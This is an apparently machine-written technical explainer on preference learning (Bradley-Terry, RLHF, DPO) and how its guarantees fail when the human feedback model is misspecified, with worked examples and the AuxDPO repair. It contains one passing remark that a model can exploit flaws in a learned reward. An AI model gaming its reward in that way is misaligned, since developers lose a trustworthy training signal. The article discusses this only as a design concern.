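# How preference learning guarantees hold up when the model of the human is wrong

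## What does a preference learning guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from the choices they make. For example, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The program uses many such choices to estimate a score for every possible answer, including answers nobody has rated. A second program learns to produce answers with high scores. Researchers have applied preference learning to robots, games and recommender systems. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT and many later chat assistants.

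Every program that learns preferences from people's choices needs an assumption about how those choices depend on what people want, because a choice doesn't directly show how much a person values each option. Theorists have proved that if the assumption is right and the data are good enough, the program's estimate of what people want approaches the truth at a known rate. No simple formula captures how real people choose, so the practical value of these guarantees depends on how much they weaken when the assumption is wrong.

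### From wants to choices

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each response a number for how much the person wants it. A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, such as a language model, gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The feedback model is the assumed rule for how a person's choices depend on the reward function. Its main part is usually a link function, which converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that the person prefers the first to the second.

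The usual link is the logistic curve, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. It gives the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Under this model, a person is equally likely to choose either of two options with equal rewards. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the person chooses it with probability 73%. The probability rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and to more than 99% for a difference of 5. The unit of reward has no meaning apart from these percentages.

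Under the formula, differences in score add up, so if people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must pick A over C 88% of the time. The formula also rules out cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the theory, that real preferences sometimes form such cycles.

Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice. Choices can therefore never reveal such a shift, but this is harmless because the shift also leaves the best policy unchanged under the standard RLHF objective, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed.

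### One comparison, worked through

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function before any data arrive. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and only two candidate reward functions. A is worth 2 more than B under the pro-A candidate, and B is worth 1 more than A under the pro-B candidate. The prior assigns 30% to the pro-A candidate and 70% to the pro-B candidate.

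The person now picks A. The Bradley-Terry model gives that pick a probability of 0.88 under the pro-A candidate and 0.27 under the pro-B candidate. These two numbers are the likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines them with the prior into a posterior, the probability after seeing the data:

$$P(\text{pro-A}\mid \text{A picked})=\frac{0.30\times 0.88}{0.30\times 0.88+0.70\times 0.27}\approx 0.58$$

A second pick of A would raise it to 82%.

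Maximum likelihood, the method most RLHF systems use to fit a reward, drops the prior and picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. If A wins 7 comparisons out of 10, its estimated lead is $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$, the lead at which the model predicts that A wins 70% of the time. If A has won its only comparison, the estimate is infinite, because a larger lead always makes that win more probable. Theorems avoid this by capping the size of the reward.

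Two more quantities recur throughout the theory. KL divergence measures how far a predicted distribution $q$ is from the real one $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero only when a candidate's predictions match people's actual choice probabilities. If people split evenly between A and B, the divergence is 0.12 for the pro-B candidate, which predicts 27% for A, and 0.43 for the pro-A candidate, which predicts 88%.

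Regret is the total reward a learner loses, over all rounds, by not following the best policy. If A gives 2 more reward than B, a learner that shows B ten times has a regret of 20. Bayesian regret averages this total over problems drawn from a prior. For a learner that trains once on a fixed batch of comparisons, theorists instead measure suboptimality, the gap in expected reward between the best policy and the one the learner ends up with.

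### The RLHF pipeline and its shortcut

RLHF usually begins by training a language model on good example answers. The result serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Two stages follow. In the first, people compare pairs of its responses, and the developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\hat r)=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

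where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. This is maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. In the second stage they train the policy to score well on the fitted reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

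The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy under this objective is $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. Overrating a response by half a point therefore multiplies its odds by about 1.6 when $\beta=1$ and by about 148 when $\beta=0.1$.

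Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns that form around. Solved for the reward, it gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in any comparison between two responses. So developers can put the policy itself into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and train in one step:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

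DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It keeps the feedback model, so an error in the feedback model affects the policy more directly.

### What preference data still does

Developers rely less on preference data than they did in 2023. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can reward the model for passing the check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, partly because a model can exploit flaws in a learned reward. It reserves learned rewards for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness, which are mostly hard to check.

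*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes such a split. The model's developers use verifiers for checkable tasks and a reward model for the rest. The reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and they train it on curated preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss, the same kind of loss as in the pipeline above. They also added a second verifier that cuts the training reward when the reward model reaches the right preference through flawed reasoning. In a 200-step training test, this addition improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

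The larger laboratories disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the material for post-training (the training that follows the initial pass over large amounts of text), and Google (2026) lists it again in a July summary of training content for the same family of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers who help through "preference selection", and a post-training process aimed at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's account of training does not explain how the workers' selections are used, so it is unclear whether a Bradley-Terry loss is involved. The theorems apply most directly to training where human judgement is the only measure of success. Such training is a smaller share of the total than it used to be, but it covers much of what people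 mean by a model being helpful.

### A guarantee in full

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a result that is old for the field but still a good example, because it is simple enough to show where it relies on each assumption.

They take the reward to be linear: $r(x,y)=\theta^{\star}\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the response and $\theta^\star$ is an unknown list of weights. (In a language model, $\phi$ would be the output of the network with its last layer removed.) The features have length at most $L$ and the weights length at most $B$. People compare $n$ fixed pairs and choose by the Bradley-Terry model. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

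$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the expression well behaved. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the main part of the error.

$\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible reward differences, $1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. (The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, but the proof uses $2LB$, the largest possible difference.) When one response is far better than the other, people nearly always pick it, so their picks carry little information about how much better it is. Raising $LB$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 35.

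The matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes which pairs people compared by averaging the products of the feature differences across all pairs. The bound weights error by $\Sigma$, so it is tight for combinations of features that often differed within a pair and loose for those that rarely did.

The proof relies on the loss having curvature at least $\gamma$ in every direction the data explored, so if its slope at the true weights $\theta^\star$ is small, its minimum must lie close to $\theta^\star$. That slope is an average of $n$ terms, one per comparison, and each term contains the gap between the person's choice (coded 1 or 0) and the Bradley-Terry model's probability of a 1. If people choose by that model, the gaps have mean zero, and because they are also independent, their average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Under a wrong link function the gaps need not have mean zero, so the slope at $\theta^\star$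 may not shrink toward zero however much data is collected, and the proof fails.

#### Why a good estimate can give a bad policy

Even with every assumption about people granted, the obvious next move can fail. The greedy policy picks whichever response has the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues built a case with four actions, three features and true weights $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$:

| Action | Features | True reward |
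| --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of the $n$ rounds, which gives an accurate estimate of the second weight. The only evidence about the first weight is a single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. The worse action, $a_2$, wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood typically makes the first weight positive, and the greedy policy then picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, losing at least one point compared with $a_4$. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1, because extra comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ give no information about the first weight.

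This is consistent with the error bound because the lone comparison contributes only $1/n$ to $\Sigma$, so an error of 1 in the first weight counts as only $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the measured error of the estimate fell as expected while the greedy policy stayed bad.

#### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism fixes this problem. The learner keeps every setting of the weights that the error bound allows, rather than a single estimate. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of those settings and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ score very low because their values depend on the first weight, which is poorly known. The value of $a_4$ depends only on the second weight, which the data estimate accurately, so with enough comparisons the learner picks $a_4$.

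For the pessimistic policy, the suboptimality is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\ \cdot\ \Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^\star(x))-v\big]\Big\|_2$$

The first factor is the estimation error again. The second is coverage, which measures how well the compared pairs represent the responses of the best policy, $\pi^\star$. The vector $v$ is a fixed reference point, which the learner can subtract because only differences in reward matter. In the four-action example the coverage factor is close to 1. If the best policy's responses have features that hardly any comparisons varied, the factor is large and the guarantee is weak. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^\star$, so the learner can at least compete with the policies that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues also showed that no method can improve on the bound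 by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so the dependence on coverage is not an artefact of the proof.

They see this as a justification for the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy it started from, and so where the data are. The KL penalty is a rough substitute for pessimism, because it discourages distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward is uncertain, while pessimism penalizes only uncertainty.

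The theorem also does not fully cover the networks that developers train in practice. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, the error bound gains a term that does not shrink as data accumulate, and the 2023 paper leaves open how to remove it. With unlimited data, the true reward still minimises the loss, because the expected loss equals a fixed amount plus the KL divergence between real and predicted choices. But this does not show how fast a real network reaches that minimum, or whether training finds it at all.

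### What the theorem takes for granted

Other guarantees differ in their algebra, but most lean on some version of the same five assumptions.

1. A true reward exists. One fixed function lies behind all the choices. A person whose preferences run in a circle has no such function, and a pool of labellers who want different things may not have one either.
2. The link function is known. It is the logistic curve, and the learner uses the logistic curve.
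3. The true reward is realizable, meaning that it is among the learner's candidates. Here that requires some weighting of the known features to reproduce it exactly. If people care whether an answer is true and no feature tracks truth, no amount of data will supply the missing feature.
4. People's errors are independent noise. A slip in one comparison makes a slip in the next no more likely, and slips average out. A labeller who always favours the longer answer breaks this, since the same error returns every time.
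5. The data have coverage.

Methods differ in how much coverage they need. Raheja and Pochhi distinguish partial coverage, in which the data represent the responses of the best policy, from global coverage, in which the data represent the responses of every policy. Partial coverage is enough for the pessimistic learner. According to a theorem that the survey credits to Song and colleagues, DPO and similar methods that train on a fixed batch need global coverage to guarantee that they reach the best policy.

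Coverage is the one assumption on the list that a developer can inspect. The matrix $\Sigma$ depends only on which pairs people compared, not on how they answered, so a developer can calculate the coverage factor for any given policy and collect more comparisons where coverage is poor. The remaining assumptions are about people, and nobody can check them against the true reward because nobody observes it.

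### Three ways of being wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the truth. The prior, the feedback model or the set of candidates can be misspecified, and the example with two candidates shows how the effects differ.

A wrong prior usually only delays learning. If the prior had given the pro-A candidate 1% instead of 30%, four straight picks of A would have raised its probability above 50%. The exception is a prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. Maximum likelihood has no prior, so this failure cannot affect the theorem above. It matters for posterior sampling, in which the learner draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts on it, because the classic theorems for that method average regret over the prior.

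When the feedback model is wrong, more data can make the learner's estimates worse. Suppose the labeller always clicks the left-hand answer, and A always appears on the left. The clicks contain no information about what the labeller wants, so the learner's probability for the pro-A candidate should stay at 30%. A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model instead raises it to 58% after one click and above 99.99% after ten.

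The set of candidates is too small if, for example, people choose exactly by the Bradley-Terry model and are indifferent between A and B, because neither candidate values the two answers equally. As evenly split choices accumulate, the posterior settles on the pro-B candidate. This is the best-fitting reward, meaning the one whose predictions are closest to the real choices in KL divergence. The learner becomes certain that B is worth one point more, though nobody thinks so. Adding a third candidate with no difference between the answers would fix this. Adding more rewards would not help with the labeller who clicks on the left, because there the learner misinterprets the clicks.

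Choices alone may not show which of these faults is present. For example, people can split evenly between A and B because they are indifferent, or because they are tired and click at random even though they strongly prefer A.

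## What does the learner settle on when none of its hypotheses is true?

As data accumulate, a learner whose candidates are all wrong puts nearly all of its probability on the best-fitting reward, the candidate closest to people's real choices in KL divergence. Statisticians call this the pseudo-true value. Maximum likelihood settles on the same candidate. The basic mathematics is the same whether the candidates are all wrong because the link function has the wrong shape, because the data pool people who want different things, or because the class of reward functions is too small.

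The best-fitting reward can rank responses in an order that doesn't match what people want. It can also change depending on which pairs people compare, even if their preferences stay the same.

### Why the posterior moves to the best fit

Take two candidate reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Under Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that choice. After $n$ choices $c_1,\dots,c_n$,

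$$\log\frac{P(r_1\mid \text{data})}{P(r_2\mid \text{data})}=\log\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_{r_1}(c_i)}{p_{r_2}(c_i)}$$

If the choices are independent draws from the real distribution $p$, the law of large numbers applies to the sum, and its average term approaches

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{r_2})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{r_1})$$

This is positive whenever $r_1$ fits better, so the odds in favour of $r_1$ grow exponentially with $n$, whether or not $r_1$ is true. A nonzero prior contributes one fixed term, which the sum outweighs once $n$ is large enough.

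In the earlier example, where people were indifferent between A and B, the pro-B candidate's divergence was about 0.31 lower than the pro-A candidate's, so its log-odds rise by that much per comparison. Twenty evenly split comparisons multiply its odds by about 530.

Two candidates can also tie exactly. Suppose people are indifferent between A and B, and the candidates are "A is worth 1 more" and "B is worth 1 more". Both fit equally badly. Each choice is equally likely to move the log-odds between them up or down by 1, so after 10,000 comparisons the log-odds are typically around 100 away from where they started. The learner is then almost certain of one candidate, and chance decided which.

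With infinitely many candidates, the argument needs more care, because some poor candidate may fit the data by chance however much data there is. Robert Berk proved a general version for posteriors in 1966. Halbert White worked out the counterpart for maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later extended the Bayesian result to much larger classes of candidates.

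### Why it becomes certain of a wrong answer

Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons and B beats C in 90%, but A beats C in only 40%. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce these figures. The log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which sum to 4.80. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this sum is always zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once.

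*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse: if the log-odds sum to zero around almost every triangle of responses, some reward function reproduces the choices exactly. Choices can fail this test without forming a cycle. If A beat C 90% of the time, the ranking would be consistent, but the sum would still be 2.20, because the model requires A to beat C 98.8% of the time.

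When people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are 0.42, 0 and −0.42. They predict that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%, each off by 30 percentage points. The average KL divergence from the real choices is 0.21 per comparison, only slightly better than the 0.25 of a model that treats every comparison as a coin toss. A bigger network wouldn't help. Wills and colleagues split DPO's avoidable loss into a part that shrinks as the network grows and a part that depends on the triangle sums and does not shrink.

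The learner's stated uncertainty does not reflect any of this. With a flat prior and 3,000 comparisons, its 95% credible interval for A's lead over C runs from 0.73 to 0.94. This means it is 95% sure that people would pick A over C between 67% and 72% of the time, when they actually do so 40% of the time. With 300,000 comparisons, the interval is ten times narrower but has about the same centre.

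The interval shrinks because its width depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. A comparison to which the model gives probability $q$ adds $q(1-q)$ to that curvature, regardless of how accurate $q$ is. So the curvature grows in proportion to $n$, and the interval narrows like $1/\sqrt n$, even if the model is wrong.

When the model is right, this narrowing is justified. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem then applies: the posterior approaches a bell curve around the maximum likelihood estimate, and, as *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) sets out, a 95% credible interval also becomes a valid 95% confidence interval. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) extended the theorem to wrong models. The posterior still approaches a bell curve, now around the best-fitting value, with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ is the average curvature per comparison. But the estimate itself varies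 from one dataset to the next with covariance

$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1}DV^{-1}$$

where $D$ is the covariance of one comparison's contribution to the slope of the log-likelihood. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. $D$ equals $V$ if the model is right, and the two formulas then agree. If the model is wrong they generally differ, and *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes that credible sets can't be expected to have valid coverage.

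*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that the error in the interval's width can go in either direction. In the three-response example, the error is small. If chance decides which pair people see each time, the interval for A's lead over C should be about 12% wider. If the developer fixes the number of comparisons per pair in advance, the interval is about 8% too wide. Neither correction moves the interval's centre, so even with a perfectly calibrated interval, the best-fitting reward still wrongly predicts that most people prefer A to C.

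This theory fits simple reward models better than neural ones. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves the limit for wrong models without the usual smoothness conditions if the log-likelihood is concave. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave when the reward is linear. For the general case, Kleijn and van der Vaart's concrete conditions include a non-singular information matrix, according to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019). A neural network doesn't meet that condition if many settings of its weights give the same output.

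### Two harsher results, and tempering as a reply

So far the learner has at least found the best of its bad candidates. Two results suggest that even this may be optimistic.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, showed that an arbitrarily small change to a Bayesian model can reverse its conclusions if the data are recorded finely enough. For a given model and quantity of interest, there are other models, arbitrarily close by standard measures of distance, that give posterior estimates near the largest and smallest values the quantity could take. The proof works because any particular finely recorded dataset is extremely improbable, so a tiny amount of probability in the right place can dominate the posterior.

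A sequence of 10,000 choices between two answers records far more detail than a single choice. Suppose one model gives each observed choice a probability of 50% and another gives it 51%. Over 10,000 choices, their log-likelihoods differ by about 198, which is enough to overturn almost any prior. The second model would be very unlikely to have this advantage on every choice unless someone built it around the data, which is roughly what the proof does. The result is best read as a warning that closeness in the ordinary sense guarantees nothing, not as a prediction of what will usually happen.

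In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found a failure that needs no such construction. They ran simulations with linear regression models of increasing size. The candidates included the true regression line, and the models were wrong only in assuming equal noise everywhere, when about half of the data points had no noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards larger and worse models.

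An average of many bad predictions can be closer to the truth than any single candidate's prediction. Bayes' rule favours collections of candidates whose average prediction is good, so the posterior can predict well as a whole while almost every candidate in it is poor. A learner that acts on a single draw from such a posterior is therefore likely to act on a poor candidate. A Bradley-Terry model with a handful of features is probably too small for this to happen, but a neural reward model might be large enough.

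Their repair is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(r\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ P(r)\cdot p(\text{data}\mid r)^{\eta}$$

A small $\eta$ makes the learner update less on each observation. If a faulty pipeline entered every label ten times, the ordinary posterior would be too narrow by a factor of about 3.2, and $\eta=0.1$ would correct the width exactly. In practice nobody knows the right value. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it by checking how well individual draws from the posterior predict the next data point, and in their simulations this mostly fixed the problem.

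Tempering reduces false certainty, but a fixed $\eta$ doesn't change which candidate fits best. In the three-response example with 3,000 comparisons, $\eta=0.1$ widens the interval for A's lead over C to $[0.49, 1.17]$, which still excludes $-0.41$, the value that corresponds to people's real choices.

### The answer depends on which pairs people compare

The fit above used all three pairs. Now suppose people compare only two of them:

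| Pairs compared | Fitted rewards of A, B, C | Ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Real figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB and BC | 2.20, 0, −2.20 | A, B, C | A beats C 98.8% | 40% |
| BC and AC | −0.41, 2.20, 0 | B, C, A | A beats B 6.9% | 90% |
| AB and AC | 0, −2.20, 0.41 | C, A, B | B beats C 6.9% | 90% |

In the top row, A's lead over C is 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39, and $\sigma(4.39)$ is 98.8%. In the middle row, A trails C by 0.41 and C trails B by 2.20, so A trails B by 2.60, and $\sigma(-2.60)$ is 6.9%.

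Each response comes first in one of the three fits, though people's preferences are the same throughout. Each fit perfectly reproduces the preferences on the two pairs it was fitted to, so a developer who checked the reward model on fresh comparisons of those pairs would find nothing wrong.

Leaving out a pair is an extreme case, but changing the proportions is enough. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the usual situation in RLHF, where both responses in a comparison come from one policy $\pi$. They showed that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward $r^\pi$ satisfies, for every response $y$ that the policy can produce,

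$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}\big[\sigma(r^\pi(y)-r^\pi(z))\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is $y$'s real average win rate against responses from $\pi$, so the fit gets these averages right even if it gets every individual pair wrong. The left-hand side rises with $r^\pi(y)$, so the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against the policy's responses.

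If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, A has the highest average win rate at 60%, followed by B at 50% and C at 40%, counting a response's match with itself as half a win. If the policy instead produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, B's average rises to 66% because B nearly always beats C, while A's falls to 52%. The fitted reward is then 0.60 higher for B than for A, although people pick A over B 90% of the time in direct comparisons.

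Theorem 2 of Munos and colleagues generalizes this. If the best-fitting reward mispredicts any pair, then some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions has a different best-fitting reward. One can prove this by taking a mispredicted pair $y,y'$ and sampling $y'$ more often. The real and predicted average win rates of $y$, which were equal before, change by different amounts, so the old reward no longer satisfies the equation.

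This matters most when developers alternate between collecting comparisons and training. Each round of training changes what the policy produces, so the next reward model can differ from the last even if the labellers' preferences stay the same. Munos and colleagues suggest learning a preference model instead, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will choose. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the real choice probability for each pair, which doesn't depend on how often the pair comes up. However, a preference model doesn't provide a single score to maximise.

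Many public leaderboards rank language models by Bradley-Terry scores. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) instead define the score directly as a function of the choice probabilities, for example as each model's average win rate against all the others, so it is meaningful even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. In the running example, these averages are 65% for A, 50% for B and 35% for C. The scores still depend on the list of opponents, but the analyst now chooses that list openly.

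### DPO when the policy class is too small

The same thing can happen even when people choose exactly by the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward $r^\star$. DPO's candidate rewards are the set $\mathcal R^\beta$ of functions $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is a policy that the network can represent. The derivation of DPO assumes that the network can represent every policy, which real networks can't do.

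Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that, with unlimited data, DPO finds

$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R^\beta}\ \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{r^\star}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{r}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons of each pair. This is the best-fitting reward again, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If $r^\star$ is in the set the weights don't matter, because the divergence can be zero for every pair at once. If it isn't, they decide the outcome.

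#### Three responses and one parameter

Their example has a good, a best and a poor response, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives these responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has probability one third and the average reward is 1.

Up to a constant, the rewards that this policy can express are $t$, $-t$ and 0, with $t=\beta\theta$. It can't place both the good and the best response above the poor one. The comparisons of good with poor fit exactly at $t=1$, those of best with poor at $t=-2$, and those of good with best at $t=-0.5$. DPO has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the counts:

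| Comparisons (good–best, best–poor, good–poor) | Method | $\theta$ | Probability of good, best, poor | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With 50 comparisons of the good response with the poor one, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three, and the average reward falls below its starting value. DPO does well when the comparison counts are balanced. Neither sampling noise nor poor coverage causes the failure, because the loss uses the exact choice probabilities and the reference policy gives every response the same probability. Global coverage may be necessary for DPO to reach the best policy, but this example shows that it isn't sufficient.

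Two-stage RLHF would not have failed here, provided its reward model was accurate. Its second stage searches for the policy with the best penalised reward among those the network can represent. The starting policy is one of them, so the average reward can't fall.

#### The repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number that the loss adds to the policy's implicit reward. If these numbers were unrestricted, they could fit all the choices by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. So the method restricts them to changes in reward that, to a first approximation, would not alter the policy that RLHF produces.

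In the example, a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between the good and the best response and leaves the poor one roughly alone. Only the difference between the good and best rewards therefore matters to the policy, and the extra numbers may raise both by the same amount. The true rewards then split exactly:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)+(1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$$

The policy accounts for the first part, which gives $t=-0.5$, and the extra numbers account for the second. Every pair now fits perfectly, so the counts no longer affect the result.

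The guarantee holds only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. The $\theta$ values in the table are for $\beta=1$, which isn't especially large. At this $\beta$, the exact RLHF optimum for this policy class is about $\theta=-1.0$, with an average reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction, but only about halfway to that optimum.

Gopalan and colleagues trained three small language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data, though IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, beat AuxDPO in at least one. The researchers also had the 8-billion-parameter model generate answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. It got 25.4% right before training, 27.1% after DPO on a general preference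 dataset and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When training used questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO.

These scores don't prove that limited capacity was DPO's problem, because the extra parameters could help in other ways. The runs that trained only a small part of the network are better evidence, because the policy class is smallest there and AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO.

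### Whether RLHF or DPO suffers more

An earlier analysis seems to favour DPO. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assumed that people choose by the Bradley-Terry model but that the true reward is not linear in the known features. The best linear approximation is off by at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ on any response. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the cost of the KL penalty, their upper bounds on suboptimality are:

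$$\text{RLHF: }\ \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}\qquad\quad \text{DPO: }\ \frac{\Lambda_P\,d_P}{\beta n}+\min\big\{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}},\ \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\|\pi^\star)\big\}$$

Here $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy parameters, and $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ measure coverage. $\pi^\star$ is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, and $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ is the closest policy to it in the policy class. RLHF's bound contains an error term of $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ that more data does not reduce, whereas DPO's bound can shrink to zero if the developer lowers $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows.

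The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions. Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class can represent the best penalised policy, so only the reward class is too small. Gopalan and colleagues drop that assumption and suppose instead that RLHF's reward model is accurate. Each method is hurt by the limits of the model it fits to the comparisons, which is the reward model for RLHF and the policy for DPO.

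The three-response example shows how much the assumption matters. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, DPO's fit is $t=0.40$ for any $\beta$, so $\theta=0.40/\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ then moves nearly all the probability to the good response, which is one point worse than the best. More data in the same proportions doesn't help. In practice both the reward model and the policy are large networks, and it's hard to know which of them lacks the capacity that matters.

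### What holds without the Bradley-Terry model

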